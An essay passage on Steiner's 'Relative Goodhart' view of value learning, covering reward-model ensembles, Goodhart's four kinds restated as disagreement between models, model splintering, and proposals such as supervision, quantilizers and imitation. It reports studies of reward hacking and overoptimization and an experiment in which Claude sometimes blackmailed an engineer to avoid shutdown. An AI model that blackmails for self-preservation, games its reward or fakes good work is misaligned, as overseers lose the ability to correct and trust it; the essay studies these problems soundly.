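A commenter on the essay suggested making an AI cautious by training several value models separately, on slightly different data or from different random starting points. The variance of their predictions would then map the domain of validity. The AI may explore where the models agree but should stay away from where they don't. The commenter also proposed discounting future rewards more heavily when the models predict them less precisely, so that a plan with a large but uncertain reward might count no more than one with a modest, reliable reward.

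Researchers have since tried a similar approach with reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI's answers. In an early test, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained five small ones on its judgements. They then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score from the small models. Compared with using one small model, the ensemble improved the final result by about 30%, or by about 75% when they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training data. With the mislabelled data, choosing from more answers by mean score eventually gave worse results, while using the minimum score or penalising variance between the scores avoided this. Caution helped even though the large model provided a true standard,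 which is another reason not to tie caution to the absence of True Values.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came closer to testing Steiner's picture of models that agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained networks. On familiar data the models were about equally accurate (71.4% on one summarization task for the largest size, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). But on two of the tasks, when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Ensembles, including ones that used the mean of their members' scores minus the standard deviation, did better than single models but still failed where all the members shared an error. For instance, systems tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries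 that were too short, and those tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.

Eisenstein and colleagues also faced a small version of the problem of comparing sugar with dancing. Their training data determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding any constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt would fit the data equally well. Because the constant could differ between models, the median or minimum of several models' scores would be meaningless. They therefore altered the training to pull the scores towards a common zero.

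An error common to all the judges can't be detected from their scores, however many judges there are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) writes each judge's score, leaving aside fixed offsets, as the answer's true quality q plus that judge's error e. If we add any quantity h to q and subtract it from every judge's e, all the scores stay the same, and so does the disagreement between the judges. In one of the paper's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors if those errors are equally large.

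They also compared rules for combining five judges on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each, and the best single judge for 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear, though across all possible panels, five judges beat single judges by a modest 2.8 percentage points. The test was hard because only 3% of the answers, which a small model wrote, were correct. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how another form of caution, conservative early training meant to keep a model close to a trusted reference, can worsen reward hacking when the model later continues learning in unfamiliar situations.

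Steiner sees a deeper limitation: such an ensemble covers only a small fraction of the reasonable models. Its members differ in their random starting points or pretraining, but they all describe people in the same way. For example, five networks trained on the addict's ratings will probably all predict that he wants heroin. Their variance will be low, so the AI will treat his Tuesday evening as a safe case. To reveal the conflict, the ensemble would have to include a model that represents compulsion.

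### When every option is new

Under *Goodhart: Endgame*, a commenter summarized Steiner's advice and added that we implicitly trust our own future preferences in weird situations, "because what else can we do?" Steiner disagreed only with this addition, saying he wouldn't trust his own evaluations in such situations, certainly not in ones chosen to make his evaluations weird. He would trust a good AI to look at those situations and avoid them. The commenter replied that sometimes every option is out of distribution because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies, but agreed that adversarially chosen situations are a serious problem.

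The second definition of a domain of validity gives Steiner part of an answer, because a new situation can still fall inside the domain if the models agree about it. The first smallpox vaccine was new, but almost any reasonable model of a parent would have implied that she wanted her child to survive. If people's minds were uploaded into computers, models that agree about her today might disagree about whether the upload was still her child. If every available future contains something like that, including the one in which the AI does nothing, the AI can't stay inside the domain. A cautious rule can still rank the options by how badly the models disagree, but even the top-ranked option may be bad.

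### Can a language model act on what people say?

A language model could represent meta-preferences as text about text, such as a sentence saying that it is bad to call bank robbery good. Steiner thinks language models are good at stating meta-preferences but is dissatisfied with the ways of getting the models to act on those preferences. If a person describes how they want to be modelled, a language model cannot easily revise its model of them to match. In another post, Steiner considered having GPT-3 grade its own answers to ethical questions and learn from the grades, but expected the training to exploit flaws in the grading.

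Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) bears on this doubt. The researchers wanted to stop the language model Claude from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which it sometimes did in fictional tests. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI's answers in the training examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

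A much smaller set of conversations worked even better. In these, a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. Claude drafted the advice, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Training on these conversations cut the rate to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

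So a written description of good conduct can change what a language model does in situations that look nothing like the description. This is more than Steiner's remarks suggest. The rewriting step also resembles the self-correction he doubted, although Claude learned from the revised answers rather than from grades. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open questions in its spirit and to blackmail less, so the effect went beyond reciting the text. But Kutasov and colleagues found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

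The experiments don't test whether Claude would change its model of a user because the user explained how he wanted to be understood, which is the ability Steiner asked about. The constitution describes Claude, not the person talking to it, and it took effect through training on millions of words. The tests also concern cases like the burning boat, where nobody disputes what the humans wanted. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely on this evaluation, but adds that fully aligning highly intelligent models remains unsolved.

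What a model learns from training on documents doesn't always carry over to realistic situations, either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the aligned action, and another copy on documents in which they choose the misaligned one. The two differed on questions close to the documents, but showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations and agent tasks. OpenAI left out safety training and used invented scenarios rather than an account of one model's character, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they do suggest that the kind of text matters a good deal.

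### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the target of alignment. They agree with Steiner that people construct their preferences and that these vary with context. When someone's preferences change through addiction or drift, they argue, the new ones aren't better informed than the old, and an AI can't determine from the preferences alone which to serve. They propose aligning each AI with norms for its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending that one is better. It puts her values ahead of her immediate requests where they conflict, and refuses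 to harm others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think current practice is already closer to this than its vocabulary suggests. People who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than report what they would like for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also wouldn't simply add up everyone's preferences. Most users might enjoy an AI that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could still deserve a veto.

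This approach handles some of Steiner's conflicts well. An assistant that hands hard choices back to the person doesn't need a paperclip tie-breaker, and one with something like a doctor's duties could offer the addict treatment without first deciding which model of him is correct. Public agreement also provides a stopping point for the regress of meta-preferences. But an assistant that puts a man's values ahead of his requests still needs a model of him to work out which of his wants are values. The norms help most where a role is well understood, and nobody has agreed on the duties of an AI that looks after a galaxy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather not create that role. They want many AI systems, each bound by its own norms, instead of one that optimizes the world on everyone's behalf.

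## Goodhart's law restated as disagreement between models

Goodhart's law is usually stated as a comparison between a proxy and the thing it stands for. But if no model of a person is the true one, an AI that has inferred the person's values has a proxy and nothing to compare it with. Steiner therefore puts a single model of the person in the proxy's place, and compares it not with True Values but with the rest of the models, above all the ones that come naturally to us when we reason in words. He calls the old version Absolute Goodhart and the new one Relative Goodhart. Relative Goodhart says that pushing the world to be extremely good according to one model of what people want often makes it bad according to others.

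The substitution changes nothing for the boat and the dolphins. Every reasonable model of the programmers includes a wish for the boat to finish the race, so what the models agree on can replace True Values as the standard. Steiner writes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that the two versions look alike only on easy problems, and the addict is a harder one. Under Absolute Goodhart, an AI that brings him heroin has either served his True Values or failed them, and the difficulty is finding out which. Under Relative Goodhart, an AI that single-mindedly pursues what he wants according to either model will do badly according to the other, and there may be no further fact for the AI to find.

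### The four kinds

Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which Steiner restated as disagreement between models. The restatements below are derived from Steiner's substitution and his notes on it, not quoted from him.

| Kind | Absolute form | Relative form |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score on a proxy also selects for the proxy's error, so the true value is usually lower than the score. | Choosing the highest score on one model also selects for whatever is peculiar to that model, so scores on other models are usually lower. |
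| Extremal | Worlds where the proxy is extreme may be unlike the worlds in which it tracked the true value. | Worlds where one model's score is extreme may be unlike the worlds in which the models agreed. |
| Causal | If the proxy and the true value were only correlated, raising the proxy may leave the true value unchanged. | If two models' scores were only correlated, raising one may leave the other unchanged. |
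| Adversarial | Someone with other aims who knows the proxy can raise it in ways that don't serve the true value. | Someone with other aims who knows which model an AI uses can raise its score in ways that other models count as bad. |

Readers of Garrabrant's taxonomy illustrated the absolute forms with height as a proxy for basketball ability. The tallest players aren't usually the best (regressional). Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk (extremal). A team that put its players in high heels would make them taller but slower (causal), and players have exaggerated their height to impress scouts (adversarial). In all of these cases, a game of basketball would show who can play, but the relative forms have no equivalent test.

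### Two models and one plan

The regressional kind is easy to calculate. Take two models of a person, A and B, which score the same plans:

A = S + X

B = S + Y

S is the part the models share, X appears only in A, and Y appears only in B. All three are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a plan scores 4 on A. Because S and X vary equally, each contributes 2 on average. B contains the same S, but Y had no influence on the choice of plan and averages 0, so the plan's expected score on B is 2. By the same reasoning, a plan that scores 4 on B has an expected score of 2 on A.

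In the absolute version, the expected score falls in only one direction. If V is S and the proxy U is S + X, a plan with a U of 4 has an expected V of 2, but a plan with a V of 4 has an expected U of 4, because we assumed at the start that all the noise belonged to U. With A and B, the fall is the same in both directions, and the numbers give no basis for calling either model the mistaken one. Averaging more models reduces the fall. A plan that scores 4 on the average of two such models has an expected score of about 2.7 on a third, and a plan that scores 4 on the average of ten has an expected score of about 3.6 on an eleventh.

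A fall of this kind can happen even when the right plan was chosen. In this example, among plans for which we know only the score on A, the one that scores highest on A also has the highest expected score on B. A commenter under "Goodhart Ethology" made a similar point. Steiner had imagined fitting a curve to people's ratings of actions, then taking the action with the highest predicted rating. He wrote that this would "predictably mess up" because of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate to be too high. The commenter replied that if every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the right one to pick, even though the result will disappoint us.

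Steiner agreed, and answered that unequal noise comes "for free" with curve fitting. Curves that fit the data tend to agree close to it and diverge far from it. Suppose people's ratings have mean 0 and variance 1, and two actions have predicted ratings of 5 and 3. If each prediction contains noise of variance 1, the correction halves both, to 2.5 and 1.5, and the first action still ranks higher. But if the first action is far from the data and its noise has variance 4, while the second's has variance 0.25, the corrected ratings are 1 and 2.4, and the second action ranks higher. Correcting for the curse thus favours staying close to the data.

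Steiner includes this pressure in his version of regressional Goodhart. If A differs from the other models more in some situations than in others, a search for high scores on A will tend to lead to situations where the difference is large. He notes that this makes regressional Goodhart look much like extremal Goodhart, and he regards both as simplifications of the same mathematics.

The assumption of bell curves also matters. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats optimization as selecting for high values of a goal plus an independent error. If the error is light-tailed, so that huge errors are extremely rare, one can optimize as hard as possible, but if it is heavy-tailed, one shouldn't optimize too hard. In our two models, if X has a much heavier tail than S, a plan with an enormous score on A almost certainly gets it mostly from X, so its expected score on B falls back towards 0, the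 average for a random plan. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since what is peculiar to a model of a person probably depends on the situation.

### Where more optimization does harm

Manheim and Garrabrant describe overoptimization as using a metric so much that further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". The bell-curve example hardly counts as overoptimization by that standard, because raising A by one point still raises the expected score on B by half a point. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also doubts that the original law was about regressional effects.

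The extremal kind does meet the standard. Garrabrant's abstract example, with V replaced by B, keeps the same two models but limits which plans are possible, say to those with A² + B² ≤ 25. As plans score higher on A, their average score on B rises to about 1.6, when A is a little under 4, and then falls. A plan that scores 4.9 on A scores below 1 on B, and the plan that scores 5 on A scores 0 on B. The limit is symmetric in A and B, so the plan that maximizes B scores 0 on A.

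For the causal kind of Goodhart's law, Steiner adds a case where one model is a finer-grained version of the other. An AI may find actions that have effects in the fine-grained model but none in the coarse one. For example, it could use a treadmill and a heater to give Steiner the sensations that his sugar model records for an evening of dancing, without his going dancing.

The adversarial kind of Goodhart's law can't be restated as a disagreement between models just by swapping names. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out that Garrabrant defined it in terms of agents but defined the regressional and extremal kinds statistically (an objection its author later largely dropped). A relative version must therefore include someone's aims and knowledge as well as two models. For example, a drug dealer who knew that an AI treated an addict's purchases as the addict's preferences could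 hand out free samples until the AI concluded that the addict wanted a regular supply. The dealer's wants have to come from a model too, but the example works on almost any model of him.

### Model splintering

Steiner credits Stuart Armstrong with a shorter statement of the same idea, that Goodhart's law is "model splintering for values". A model splinters when its concepts stop fitting together, or lose their clear meaning, as we move to new situations or to a more detailed model.

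Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* include examples from physics, such as the steps from Newton's mechanics to relativity and from the ideal gas laws to later ones. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, while van der Waals's law gives them a size and some attraction. The two laws give nearly the same pressure for a thin gas but different pressures for a strongly compressed one.

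The slides also give the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. While Yugoslavia lasted, one could have modelled him as loyal to Croatia, to Yugoslavia or to communism, and the models would have agreed on much of what he wanted. Once the country broke up, a Croatian patriot and a Yugoslav patriot wanted different things. Contraception similarly separated the desire for sex from the desire for children, for a larger number of people.

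The comparison with physics is helpful but limited. When two gas laws disagree, a physicist can compress the gas and measure the pressure, but nobody can measure what the Croatian really wanted all along. If asked, he may make up his mind as he answers, and a friend with the same history might answer differently. Relative Goodhart describes the splintering of values without assuming that such a measurement exists.

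In the comments on *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner said that the idea of picking something that seems good to us, given that our preferences are underdefined, was more Armstrong's than his. He thought the biggest difference between them was that he avoided the word "utility". He also thought Armstrong wanted to build imperfect models of people with existing tools, while Steiner was more interested in new methods that would learn the models' entire structure. Another commenter suggested that Armstrong wants to end up with a utility function because utility maximizers, unlike other systems, are in reflective equilibrium (roughly, they have no reason to revise their own preferences).

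### Is nothing unknowable?

Steiner calls the change of terms "a huge opportunity". We could never compare a model with True Values because we didn't know them, but when we compare models with each other, "nothing there is unknowable".

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when a general-purpose AI optimizes strongly, the developer's utility plausibly becomes negatively correlated with the proxy by default, and may decrease without bound. The developer can't locate the breakpoint, where further optimization starts to lower that utility, beforehand, so optimizing without a principled limit risks passing it. In the example with a limit on possible plans, however, anyone who has both models can find where the average on B starts to fall before carrying out any plan. But this is the breakpoint between A and B, while *Take Goodhart Seriously* is concerned with the developer's utility.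 For Steiner, that utility also has to be inferred with a model, so a different B would give a different breakpoint.

Even comparing A with B requires a common scale. If we multiply every score on B by ten, we learn nothing new about the person, but the plan that scored 4 on A now has an expected score of 20 on B instead of 2, so it no longer looks like a disappointment. Rankings avoid this problem. A score of 4 is in the top 0.25% on A, while a score of 2 on the original B is only in the top 8%. But rankings depend on which plans we include, and they don't measure how much worse one plan is than another. If the models have different states, as the dancing and sugar models do, somebody must also work out which states correspond. Steiner leaves that problem open. It may well be solvable, but until somebody solves it, much of the disagreement will remain unknown.

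The result also depends on which models we include. If we include the anti-rational reading from the cake eater's case, which is A with every sign reversed, no plan can do well on every model. If we include only A and close variants of it, the models will agree almost everywhere and the AI will see no reason for caution. Steiner would leave the choice to people's meta-preferences, which an AI also has to infer with a model. This moves the difficulty, arguably to a better place, because people can't examine V but can examine two models of the addict and argue about which to include, as they already do in courts and clinics.

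Models can also share an error, and Afrin and Shihab showed for panels of judges that an error all of them share doesn't show up in their disagreement. In the calculation above, such an error would be part of S, and averaging more models would only make us more confident in it. A believer in True Values can explain the problem by saying that all the models are far from V. Steiner needs a different explanation. He could say that the AI's models all disagree with some reasonable model that it doesn't have, such as one that represents compulsion. But that model may not exist yet. One of Armstrong's slides lists "Honour is vital" among moral claims from different periods. Most contemporary models of an eighteenth-century duellist would have described him as wanting to answer an insult, while a modern biographer might see a frightened man who wanted a way out. Comparing all the models available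 in 1750 might not have revealed this.

So the claim holds for a fixed list of models on a common scale. It is still useful because an AI can check its plans against such a list, whereas nobody can write a test for whether a plan satisfies True Values.

### Does giving up True Values make things worse?

This would not reassure the commenter who read Goodhart's law as an impossibility result and expected matters to be worse, or at least different, without True Values. His inference is sound if the task stays the same. The theorem on "unhackable" reward functions even supports him. It treats the two functions alike and does not require either to be the true one, so it applies equally well to two reasonable models of a person.

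In Steiner's restatement, an AI only has to end up inside a "fuzzy blob" of values that an observer could attribute to us, rather than hit the "vanishingly small target" of True Values. Whether this is easier depends on what counts as being inside the blob. If the AI may choose any reasonable model and maximize it, the target is large, but the outcome can be terrible according to all the other models. If the AI has to do well on all of them, fewer outcomes qualify than would on any one model.

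Under the limit A² + B² ≤ 25, a plan that scores 5 on one model scores 0 on the other, but a plan can score 3.5 on both. The commenter is right that maximizing is no safer without True Values, but Steiner can reply that he no longer needs the maximum. A believer in V could also settle for less than the maximum of U, but would have no second score to use in deciding when to stop. It is unclear how far Steiner's reply extends, since with thousands of models there may be no plan that does well on all of them.

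### Three proposals

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner uses this picture to judge some proposals for making AI safe without appealing to True Values. He asks whether each one is sensitive to the broad range of human values, lets people express their meta-preferences, is conservative about pushing the world off-distribution, and avoids obviously bad things.

Human supervision means checking an AI's work so thoroughly that faking good work is harder for it than doing it. Steiner thinks this is great at avoiding obviously bad things while people understand what the AI is doing, and that it "fails dramatically" when they don't. People can in principle give feedback on anything they value, but they may not be able to convey much about their values if they only judge plans the AI proposes. They would probably notice and stop most attempts to push the world into a strange state, though some situations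 might disable their normal reactions. He is least sure about meta-preferences. Feedback might teach the AI a practical way of understanding its supervisors, or the AI might never learn the kind of reasoning they want from it.

Better tools for looking inside an AI would help, but a tool that explains a complicated AI has to learn how people want things explained. Learning this involves much of the same problem as value learning, and Steiner's question about meta-preferences applies to the tool too.

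Other proposals limit how much an AI changes the world, how much power it gains or how hard it optimizes. For instance, a quantilizer picks at random from the 1% of ordinary plans that a proxy ranks highest. In the two-model example with a limit on plans, it would usually choose a plan scoring between 3 and 4.5 on A, where plans still average more than 1 on B. It would seldom get near the edge, where the average on B falls to 0. Steiner thinks such limits help keep an AI in familiar situations, which is a serious drawback if we want to renovate the galaxy. In "Goodhart Ethology" he warns that a random choice from even the top 1% is poor optimization for problems that people find hard, and that repeating the choice many times makes the optimization much less mild.

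These limits don't prevent harm in familiar situations, so a designer would have to combine them with something else. Steiner objects that meta-preferences don't divide up this way, because people can have preferences about how the whole AI works. A designer can easily adjust the settings of one method for avoiding large effects, but no setting will turn it into a completely different method that people might prefer.

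Imitation does best of the approaches Steiner considers. He supposes that an AI could copy how people think, not just what they do, and could think faster and for longer. It would cover a broad range of values and a limited but important set of meta-preferences, and use something like human judgement to stay away from extremes. It would avoid most obviously bad things better than people do, which he calls "not a ringing endorsement". His main worry is that improving the reasoning enough to make it competitive would also make it less human. He answers the possible objection that imitation just puts the human utility function into the AI by saying that there is no such function to put in, and that deciding what counts as better reasoning again involves meta-preferences.

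*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to worry less about losing the resemblance. Image classifiers evidently don't see as people do, since they make mistakes on doctored pictures that no person would make, but they may still be reliable enough. The essay argues that if today's AI systems behave well because of "a complex tangle of strange alien drives", more powerful systems might behave equally well for equally strange reasons. This would help such systems pass Steiner's tests about obvious harm and perhaps about unfamiliar situations. The test about meta-preferences is harder for them, because a person may object to how an AI understands him even when he approves of everything it does. Steiner suspects that much of our unease about value learning is an objection of this kind.
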